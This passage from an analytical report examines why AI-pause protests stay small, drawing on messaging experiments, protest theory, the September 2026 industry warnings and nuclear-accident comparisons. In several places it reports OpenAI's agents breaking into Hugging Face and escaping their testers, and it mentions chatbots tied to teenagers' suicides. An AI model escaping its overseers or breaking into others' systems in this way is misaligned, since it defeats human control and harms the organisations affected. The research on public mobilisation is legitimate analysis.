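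Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from other harms either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, stories of existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate problems. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI held steady at about 60 per cent, which is another reason to doubt the steep fall that some writers cite from the Seismic Foundation.

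A real incident may persuade people more than expert warnings do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to react as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Participants stopped seeing catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

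Engagious gives no figures for the change, and the incident may not explain all of it, because the August script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it described AI as "dehumanizing", where the July version had said that AI made people "dumber". Still, the result fits the nuclear comparison, because the hacking had already happened and nobody needed to take an expert's word for it.

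The groups' policy views are less encouraging for campaigners for a pause. In the July round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included federal safety tests, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", but not a pause. Conservative men who feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself came closest to PauseAI's demand, as most of them supported a binding international agreement.

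### Effects on action

Changing someone's opinion does not always make them more willing to act. In the autumn of 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested messages about AI and jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

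Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views, so they had taken the message in. But it did not make them significantly more willing to sign any of three petitions. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no lasting effect on policy views.

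About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent signed one on Change.org. So only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign did so, compared with about 70 per cent in the Dutch petition study. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to statements, so they could test only how the statements affected people's intentions. The survey company also made them put the link at the end, away from the question about signing, which probably reduced the number of signatures.

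The results cast doubt on Trippenbach and colleagues' recommendation that the movement talk about jobs in order to grow. Their own focus groups may explain why. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. However, the experiment took place two years ago, when AI was less capable. It also didn't include a message about extinction, so it can't show whether that would work better than a message about jobs.

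Social Change Lab compared extinction with other AI harms. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it had planned to measure real actions as well as intentions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results of the preregistered trial, held in March 2026. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and scored each harm on how willing people were to act afterwards. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

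The gap between 100 and 14 is probably too wide to be an accident of wording, and a randomised comparison is better evidence than a ranking of slogans. But the scores are positions on an index that runs to 100, where small differences in behaviour can look large. They don't mean that extinction moved 14 per cent of people, or a seventh as many as pollution did. The share who signed is also for all participants together, so we can't tell from it which message won more signatures.

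The trial may also have been too small to distinguish between messages with similar scores. The funding proposal was for eight groups. If the Lab kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of people signing, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six percentage points between two groups.

The Lab also found that people were more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now or cared about the people it affected. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. These are associations, so they do not prove that making someone angry would make them sign.

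| Study | Participants | Messages compared | Opinions and intentions | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Six themes | Jobs ranked first, extinction last | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Extinction only | 60% of newcomers raised their estimate of the risk | Not measured |
| Engagious | American focus groups | Experts' warnings, then a real incident | The incident persuaded more people | Not measured |
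| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries | Three statements on jobs, or none | Pessimism raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but not willingness to sign | About 3% signed, all groups together |
| Social Change Lab, in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | 3,467 British adults | Several harms | Environment 100, jobs 58, relationships 38, extinction 14 | Over a quarter signed, all groups together |

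Evidence from outside the experiments is more favourable to messages about extinction. The founder's post contrasts the 300 people at February's London march with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, but the comparison is unfair because signing takes a minute. After the September warnings, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for binding federal safety laws, collected 29,455 signatures by late October. Comparing the two petitions is also unfair, because Care2 could recruit signers from the whole country, but its total does show that a message about extinction can get tens of thousands of people to do something easy.

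The February march was a rough test of the two messages. *One Year of PauseAI UK* reports that half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a new group that concentrates on existing harms. This might mean that campaigning on existing harms recruits people faster, although Pull the Plug could have started with more contacts. Neither message drew more than a few hundred people, so focusing on present harms instead of extinction was not enough to produce a large march.

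### The identifiable victim effect

Campaigners often assume that a movement needs an identifiable victim. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to give more help to one named person than to many anonymous ones. In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid American students five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Students who had read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who had read statistics about hunger in several African countries gave $1.17.

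Small and colleagues expected people to lose sympathy once they started to calculate. When they told students beforehand that people give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones, donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while students who saw statistics instead of her story gave $1.26. In another experiment, students gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone and $1.43 after reading her story with the statistics. If the same is true for AI, a speaker who tells the story of one child and then warns of eight billion deaths may weaken the story's effect.

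Later research found a much smaller effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 results from earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. At that size, a random person who had seen a named victim would give more than a random person who had not about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The effect was stronger when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who was not to blame for their situation.

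In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people. Naming a victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals had tended to publish positive results.

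Maier's replication rules out an effect close to the original in size, but not a correlation of 0.05, which explains 0.25 per cent of the variation and falls just inside his interval. His participants also decided what to do with imaginary money, and a difference might appear if they had to give up their own. Even so, an effect this small could not explain why a march draws 300 people when a campaign might have hoped for 30,000.

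There is even less evidence about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* draws on a message test in which the most compelling story featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports, so the victim was not the only difference. The post recommends describing dangers that people can picture instead of thought experiments about AI safety, such as asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. This is sensible advice, but the test did not measure whether vivid stories make people act.

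### The victims of AI so far

AI already has victims whom people can name. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the experts' statement on extinction in 2023 and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. They rose noticeably only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and that searching isn't campaigning, but the deaths did more than the warnings to make people look up regulation.

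However, the families' legal claims are mostly about the products. Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025, asked for damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. These measures would make an existing chatbot safer, but OpenAI could adopt them all while training a more powerful model. PauseAI's proposed treaty would pause that training but leave most current chatbots on sale, so it would not protect children who confide in them.

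British experience also suggests families can win broad rules on products without stopping the technology. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful posts that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* traces the Online Safety Act partly to her case. It made platforms responsible for moderating content and checking ages, and ministers can add new offences to it. The Act went much further than her father's original complaint, but social media companies kept developing their products.

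Trippenbach and colleagues hope that cases like Raine's could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They admit that the effort might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Liability could slow AI by making releases more expensive, as PauseAI assumes in its list of measures to slow AI, but none of these rules would halt the training of stronger models.

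Some bereaved parents have nonetheless allied themselves with people who want a pause. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI, ControlAI, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, founded. Families can support a general declaration in favour of human control without wanting a pause. But bereaved parents could reach people who would never attend a meeting about superintelligence.

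The incident that best supports a pause is the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They escaped the people testing them, as campaigners fear more powerful systems will. But the victim was a company and nobody died, so the incident evokes far less sympathy than the deaths of Setzer and Raine. Those deaths are evidence that companies sell unsafe chatbots to children, which people can believe without thinking that AI might escape human control.

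## Studies of blame, injustice and targets

In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act on a warning about AI. People are usually angry at someone or something. After the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, people could be angry at the companies that made the chatbots the two had used, but someone who hears a warning about extinction may not know whom to be angry at.

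### Gamson's injustice frame

In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) compared how news commentators and working people discussed four issues, including nuclear power and the Arab-Israeli conflict. He described three beliefs that support protest. Injustice is indignation at a wrong, and people feel it only if they think other people bear some of the blame. Agency is the belief that "we" can change things by acting together. Identity is a sense of who "we" are, usually in contrast to a "they" with different interests or values.

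An injustice frame describes a problem as a wrong that particular people are doing to others. Gamson thought that without an opponent, the target of a protest tends to remain an abstraction, such as hunger, disease or war. Human extinction could easily remain an abstraction in the same way.

Pause campaigners can fairly easily point to an injustice. Exposing people to danger without asking them looks like one, even though an unintended accident does not. This is why people blame drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the debate of September 2026, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of this when he wrote that they were "gambling with our lives".

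*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) complained that the researcher had named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. This gave his readers less sense of agency. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked Forlini what to do about the impending apocalypse, a question Forlini thought everyone should be asking.

Identity is the hardest of the three. Students facing higher fees know who they are and see each other every day, but the "we" in a warning about extinction is everyone alive, including the people building the systems. The most obvious "they" for campaigners is the AI industry, and naming it drives some sympathisers away. At the February march in London, part of the crowd chanted insults at chief executives and "techbros", which put off at least one marcher who had come out of concern about extinction.

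Gamson did not think that beliefs could fully explain who protests. People who agree with a cause may stay home because they have a sick child to look after or know nobody who is going. He also found that an issue that seems remote to one person can be a daily worry for another, which changed his earlier view that some issues are naturally close to people's lives and others remote. If that is true of AI, campaigners could make the danger feel closer by describing it differently.

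### How well injustice predicts protest

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from earlier studies to measure how strongly these beliefs go with protest. It uses "efficacy" for what Gamson called agency. Its measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

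| Belief | All studies | Approval of protest | Intention to protest | Actual or reported protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.70 (two samples) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.35 is moderate, and far stronger than the 0.05 for identifiable victims. In a comparison between someone who sees an injustice and someone who doesn't, the first will be more inclined to protest about 70 per cent of the time. In the 27 samples where researchers measured all three beliefs, the published correlations imply that the beliefs together account for about 27 per cent of the variation in how inclined people are to protest. Other things, such as free time or an invitation, must account for the rest.

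Protest correlated more strongly with feelings of injustice, such as anger and resentment (0.49), than with judgements that something was unfair (0.34). This is a problem for pause campaigners, because "cautious" was the word Americans chose most often in YouGov's poll on AI. Seeing oneself as part of a movement (0.43) also predicted protest better than belonging to the group it represents (0.34), and few people yet think of themselves as AI protesters.

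More encouragingly, injustice and efficacy predicted protest better when the grievance was new, like a tax or a planned wind farm, than when it was long-standing, like discrimination. AI is a new grievance. But van Zomeren and colleagues point out that people with a new grievance still have to develop a sense of being a group, which women or gay men facing discrimination already have.

Most of these studies measured what people said they would do. The correlations were lower for actual protest, and with 0.21 for injustice the 70 per cent falls to about 62. The drop was no longer statistically significant once van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for differences between laboratory experiments and surveys, so its size is uncertain. Intentions sometimes predict protest well. In a study that van Zomeren and colleagues cite, Dutch farmers' intentions predicted who would join demonstrations and blockades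 two years later. The Hong Kong students' plans predicted their actions much less well.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because most of the studies questioned people only once. Marching can make people angrier and more attached to a movement, which may explain some of the correlation. Van Zomeren and colleagues checked this by separating out the studies that had manipulated a belief or followed people over time. The correlation for injustice was 0.37 in these studies and 0.36 in the others, and the correlation for efficacy was the same in both groups. This is decent evidence that the beliefs cause some willingness to protest, but weaker evidence that they cause people to march. An experimenter can make students angry and immediately ask whether they would protest, while a campaigner needs the anger to last until the day of the march.

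The results also describe differences between people who share a grievance, so they can help predict which students facing higher fees will protest. They can't explain why one cause draws 300 people and another 150,000. Nobody seems to have measured the three beliefs among people worried about AI and then recorded who marched.

Psychologists still treat the model as a foundation for research on protest, according to *From who we are to what we are willing to do*. *When social movements fail or succeed* explains that later versions add morality as a predictor. This addition may suit AI protests, because people can march out of moral conviction without belonging to a wronged group.

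### Whom people blame

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in them, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

Distrust is weaker than blame, because people can distrust an executive who has done nothing to them. It is also far too common to explain who protests. If 45 per cent of American adults have no trust in these leaders, that is well over 100 million people, and slightly more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic in November. Van Zomeren and colleagues recount that sociologists made this objection to theories of injustice in the 1970s. The sociologists argued that grievances exist in almost every society, so the difference between quiet and protest must come from organisations that mobilise people.

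Many people also blame the government. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, blamed both him and the industry, complaining that the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

Each of the parties she blamed can point to another. The companies say that they are racing each other, and Trump says that slowing down would help China. A protester who wants to hold someone responsible therefore has to choose between several firms, at least two governments and the race itself, which nobody in particular decided on. This probably reduces the anger behind the campaign, but it can't be decisive. Climate marches have drawn enormous crowds, although responsibility for climate change is spread across even more companies and governments, and nearly everyone who drives a car.

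### Executives who agree with the protesters

The industry's leaders became less obvious villains on 12 September 2026, when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a plan for slowing down, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

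They were not endorsing a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But this difference is easy to miss in a headline, and a worried person could reasonably conclude that the people in charge understood the problem and that a march was unnecessary.

The same statements could make people angrier. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems do what people intend, replied to Coxon that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, Forlini reported. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied that cigarettes were deadly. Someone who believes a product might kill everyone and keeps building it seems more blameworthy than someone who thinks it is safe, although the builder would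 answer that a less careful company would take over. No experiment seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

Campaigners could instead target the executives who refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each lab should take responsibility for its own safety, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Either would fit Gamson's idea of an opponent better than Amodei does.

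The September statements can't be why earlier marches were small. But the heads of the leading labs had already signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so campaigners have faced a milder version of this problem from the start.

### The suspicion that extinction warnings are marketing

Some critics think the executives' warnings are a sales technique. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge calls apocalyptic claims a proven way for the industry to build market hype and influence regulation, while the public suffers from pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. She wrote the piece partly because her followers couldn't see how a company would gain from saying its work might kill everyone.

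Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that warnings that AI could destroy civilisation work as advertising because they imply that the product is immensely powerful. The warnings can also justify rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. They regard the fear of AI as an inverted moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. Here, they argue, the people raising the alarm run the companies, and the supposed menace is an imaginary machine with a will of its own.

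Their argument matters for protest because blaming an imaginary machine hides the people responsible. They complain that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" AI made a company's security failure look like the unpredictable behaviour of software. Gamson's theory implies the same problem, since people can't feel wronged by a program the way they can by a person. Campaigners can avoid it by saying that OpenAI failed to contain its agents.

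The critics are partly right. Large companies do sometimes benefit from rules, and Anthropic, whose chief executive wrote the most detailed plan for a slowdown, sold shares to the public two months later. But the motive for a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. Coxon had left the company and was accusing his former employers, so he was unlikely to be advertising them. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). And if fear were simply good for sales, Zuckerberg and Huang would have a reason to spread it too.

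Campaigners can also point out that many people who warn of extinction have no AI company to promote, including Stuart Russell and the independent academics who signed the 2023 statement. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that such warnings did not reduce concern about immediate problems, which also casts doubt on Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that the warnings distract the public from present harms.

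The suspicion that extinction warnings are marketing can keep people from protesting even if it is mistaken. Distrust of AI executives makes them easy to blame but also makes their warnings less credible, which may be why conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups found those warnings unconvincing. Nobody appears to have measured how many sympathisers think the warnings are marketing, so the effect on turnout is unknown.

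### What each target could grant

Whether people believe a protest can work depends partly on whether its target could do what the protesters ask. For an AI pause, the targets that could act alone can deliver the least of what protesters want.

| Target | Demand | Could the target grant it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, at its offices | Stop its own frontier work | Yes | Its rivals carry on |
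| A chief executive | Promise to pause if every other major lab does | Yes | No halt until the others promise |
| The US Congress | Pass a national pause | Only with the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses | American labs stop, Chinese labs carry on |
| The British Parliament | Pass a national pause | Yes, for work in Britain | Most frontier work continues in America |
| Governments, by treaty | Stop everywhere | No | The pause that PauseAI wants |

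ABC News notes that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, and OpenAI did pause parts of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. So protesters who stand outside one company's office and demand that it stop are asking for something concrete and possible. But the company has more reason to refuse this demand than any other, because it would lose ground to its competitors.

A treaty to halt AI is a much harder target for protesters than a local data centre. Amodei ranked possible agreements between rival governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible, followed by testing models before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A complete halt would presumably be harder still. A British marcher who wants a halt must hope that Parliament will press Washington and that Washington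 will reach an agreement with Beijing, while someone who asks a local planning board to reject a data centre can expect an answer within months.

However, a movement with a difficult target can still draw large crowds. The American nuclear freeze campaign also needed a rival superpower's agreement, and to turn out, Dutch peace marchers needed only to believe they could influence their own government.

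Stop the AI Race avoids choosing between an easy demand and a useful one by asking for a conditional promise. Any chief executive could make the promise in a sentence, and if they all did, they would all have to stop. But one refusal releases everyone else. The most prominent refusal in September came from Meta, but the group's July march had gone from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's.

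## The warnings of September 2026 as a test of a sudden event

On 8 September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. His warning almost certainly reached more people than three years of marches had. Four days later, the heads of the biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. If people stay away from AI protests because the danger feels distant, these events should have brought them out to protest.

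### Focusing events and suddenly imposed grievances

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the public agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such disasters make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem, and often lead them to press for solutions. Not every disaster has this effect, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

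The sociologist Edward Walsh found that anti-nuclear protest rose strongly around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He called the cause a "suddenly imposed grievance". Many sociologists then thought grievances were too common to explain protest, but Walsh's case suggested that a sudden new one could make a difference. As Koopmans and Duyvendak point out in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Walsh also attributed part of the rise to campaigners who were already active near Harrisburg. Residents formed at least four protest groups after the accident, and Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, found that members had come to them by two separate paths.

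Unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, which left residents with a damaged reactor nearby, the warnings of September 2026 injured nobody and affected no particular place. They therefore test only the effect of attention, while Walsh observed attention and injury together.

### From the resignation to the protests

News of rogue AI agents came before the September warnings. The Hugging Face break-in was public by August but still too little known to be a focusing event. Forlini reported that in the week of 7 September Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, published an essay about his fears for humanity.

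On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that people in the industry "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the reactions two days later, that post had 24.1 million views and a reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had 40.2 million. Forlini put the post announcing Coxon's resignation at more than 150 million. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read the posts, and fewer still lived near a protest.

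Other researchers quickly agreed with him. Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken out within 72 hours. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said his view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate the probability of extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, responded to the suspicion that the warnings were marketing by saying he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

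Coxon was on CNN by Wednesday night. The same day, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. But in Forlini's view, Coxon had given the public nothing to act on, so frightened readers still had to find a campaign themselves.

Politicians responded within a week, mostly with statements. More than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). On 15 September his deputy, Louise Haigh, told the annual congress of Britain's trade unions that the government needed to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries, Foot reported. She did not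 promise a pause. In Washington, Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence that month, but Trump opposed slowing down.

### Many sign-ups, few protesters

The warnings immediately increased PauseAI UK's membership. Miller told Foot that growth had been fairly steady for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Foot reported tens of thousands of sign-ups, a vague figure that probably came from the campaign, but even 20,000 would be nearly 90 times the number who had registered for the February march.

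The first protests after the warnings were small. Foot reports that campaigners gathered at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, but gives no head count. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to the Wednesday. Tuesday is likelier, unless campaigners came on both days, because Foot's local paper printed photographs of the protesters and IBTimes UK used a stock picture.

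About two dozen people rallied outside Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on the morning of Thursday 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The July march on OpenAI and Anthropic, two months before the warnings, had drawn perhaps ten times as many. On 18 September campaigners marched on both companies again. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, called them a "small but vocal contingent". Eastman thinks the panic is manufactured and had reason to make the crowd sound small, but no organiser seems to have claimed a large one.

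The September protests are a harsh test of whether a sudden event draws crowds, because a weekday protest arranged within days will draw fewer people than a Saturday march with months of publicity. PauseAI's London march on Saturday 21 November is a fairer test, because it took place more than ten weeks after Coxon resigned and the group had a much longer list of people to invite.

Whether that march was larger than it would have been without the warnings depends on the starting point. Growth from February's 300 marchers at the earlier rate, doubling every seven months, can explain the turnout without the warnings. But about half of those 300 came with Pull the Plug, while the November march was PauseAI's own. Starting from the roughly 150 who came with PauseAI, the same trend predicts only about 360. A crowd of 1,000, the figure Mills gave, would be nearly three times that prediction and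 good evidence of a delayed effect, but a crowd of 400 would not be evidence of one.

The warnings led many people to sign up but few to march. They probably added some marchers, since it would be strange if none of the thousands of new members had come. But even if 1,000 people marched and the warnings account for everyone above 360, that is 640 people, or about 2 per cent of a list of 30,000.

### The unequal response to Fukushima

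Nuclear accidents are a better test, because one accident frightens people in many countries at once. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 300,000 people had to leave their homes. *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) compared what happened next in Germany, France and the United States.

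In Germany about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain the day after the earthquake. Campaigners had planned it well before the accident, though Hoffman and Durlak doubt it would have been nearly as large without the meltdown. Angela Merkel's government had revived the anti-nuclear movement by extending the lives of Germany's nuclear plants in 2010, and the chain crossed a state where her party faced a difficult election two weeks later. Anti-nuclear groups also traditionally march at Easter, and in 2011 nearly 145,000 Germans joined protests at 12 sites, according to Dialogue Earth's *Nuclear fallout*.

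France relied on nuclear power far more than Germany did, but its protests that year drew between 1,000 and 5,000 people each. The United States had a handful of protests, mostly in New England, where the anti-nuclear movement had historically been strongest. American support for building more plants fell from 57 per cent in 2008 to 43 per cent after the accident. Opinion shifted a lot but hardly anyone protested, which is close to the position of the AI campaign.

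Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, studied 12 established democracies over the two years after the accident. They hypothesise that a critical event is more likely to set off intense protest when campaigners can link it to an existing policy debate and draw on existing organisations. Because they developed this hypothesis from the same 12 cases, they leave it for others to test.

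But an earlier accident supports it. After the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, winds carried radiation across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in four countries, using one national newspaper in each and always taking its highest crowd estimate. If a sudden grievance were enough to drive protest, protest should have risen by a similar amount in all four.

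| Country | Opponents of nuclear power minus supporters, 1987 | Movement before the accident | Protest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | +19 points | 80,000 people had marched against a reprocessing plant within the previous month | A surge, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage |
| Switzerland | +10 points (1990 referendum) | Dispute over a plant about to be built | A few mass demonstrations |
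| France | −3 points | Marginal since 1981 | Slightly more protests, no clear rise in participants |
| Netherlands | +27 points | Largely inactive since a failed campaign in 1981 | A few dozen people at a few rallies |

The Dutch result matters most for AI. Opposition to nuclear power was higher in the Netherlands than in the other three countries, as it had been in 1978, but hardly anyone protested. The Dutch movement was weak, and it lost its target when the government, with an election close, quickly postponed its decision on two new plants. The AI executives who endorsed a slowdown and the ministers who promised to heed the warnings may have had a similar calming effect in September 2026, although they postponed much less.

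Exposure to radiation could explain some of these differences, because average doses were higher in Germany than in France or the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak answer that nobody could measure exposure reliably in the first weeks, when the protests began, and that parts of France had readings 400 times the normal level. Germans also held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in a region that received little radiation. Radiation is invisible and most of its harm comes later, so people everywhere depended on journalists, scientists and officials to tell them how worried to be. People depend on them in the same way to judge a warning about superintelligence.

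### Does it take a disaster?

Many people who follow AI expect the public to act only after a disaster. Miller's hopeful scenario of a million marchers depends on one. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* considers a milder event, a "warning shot" in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage. After Three Mile Island, the American public grew much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded more regulation. The post advises people who want to influence AI policy to shape media coverage before such an event, perhaps with realistic fiction.

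The warnings of September 2026 give this view some support, since they involved no victims and led many people to join a mailing list but did not bring large crowds onto the streets. The nuclear cases count against its strict form. No disaster had prompted the 80,000 Germans who marched in the month before Chernobyl, or the crowd in Central Park in 1982. The French, the Dutch and the Americans each saw a real disaster on television and mostly stayed at home.

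A disaster in people's own country may lead to large protests. The demonstrations after Fukushima were Japan's largest in half a century. *A New Wave Against the Rock*, a history of the protests, attributes them to small groups of concerned individuals with no ties to political parties, so large protests do not always need a strong existing movement. Niggemeier (2015), in *Sayōnara Nukes*, asked why a broad movement appeared only after Japan had an accident of its own, and rejected grievance as the sole explanation.

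The timing of the Japanese protests fits that conclusion. The weekly rallies outside the prime minister's office began in April 2012, more than a year after the meltdown, and were small at first. They grew when the government decided in June to restart two reactors, according to Research & Development World. Unofficial police estimates of the crowd reached 20,000, and the organisers claimed more than 100,000. People had been frightened for 15 months by then, and the restart gave them a specific decision to oppose and someone to blame for it.

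So an AI accident that killed people in Britain might bring out crowds that Coxon's thread could not. The crowds would probably be larger if campaigners had a list, a date and a demand ready. Turnout would also depend on whether AI had escaped human control, as at Hugging Face, or a company had merely sold an unsafe product.

### Other changes that autumn

A single before-and-after comparison of turnout can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of other events at the time. The US election campaign, which ran until 3 November, gave politically active people something else to do but also gave candidates a reason to talk about AI. Irreplaceable, then weeks old, was already preparing its October walkout. Anthropic's share sale in November gave San Francisco protesters a new occasion to protest. Any of these could have raised or lowered turnout.

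The American election is unlikely to have affected a London march much, but other factors complicate the London case. In June, before anyone had heard of Coxon, Miller set himself the target of doubling the February crowd. PauseAI UK would therefore have put more work into its next big march anyway, and by Miller's own account turnout rises with the work. No one knows how many people would have come to a November march in a year without the warnings. Public opinion is little help in estimating that number, because most of the support for slowing AI existed before September.

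Researchers could do better by copying the Chernobyl study. Some of PauseAI's national groups are much more active than others, and Coxon's thread was visible in all their countries on the same day. Daily counts of sign-ups and protests in each country, from the summer to the end of the year, would show whether the warnings raised turnout everywhere or only where someone was already organising.

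## The October 2026 walkouts and the role of allied organisations

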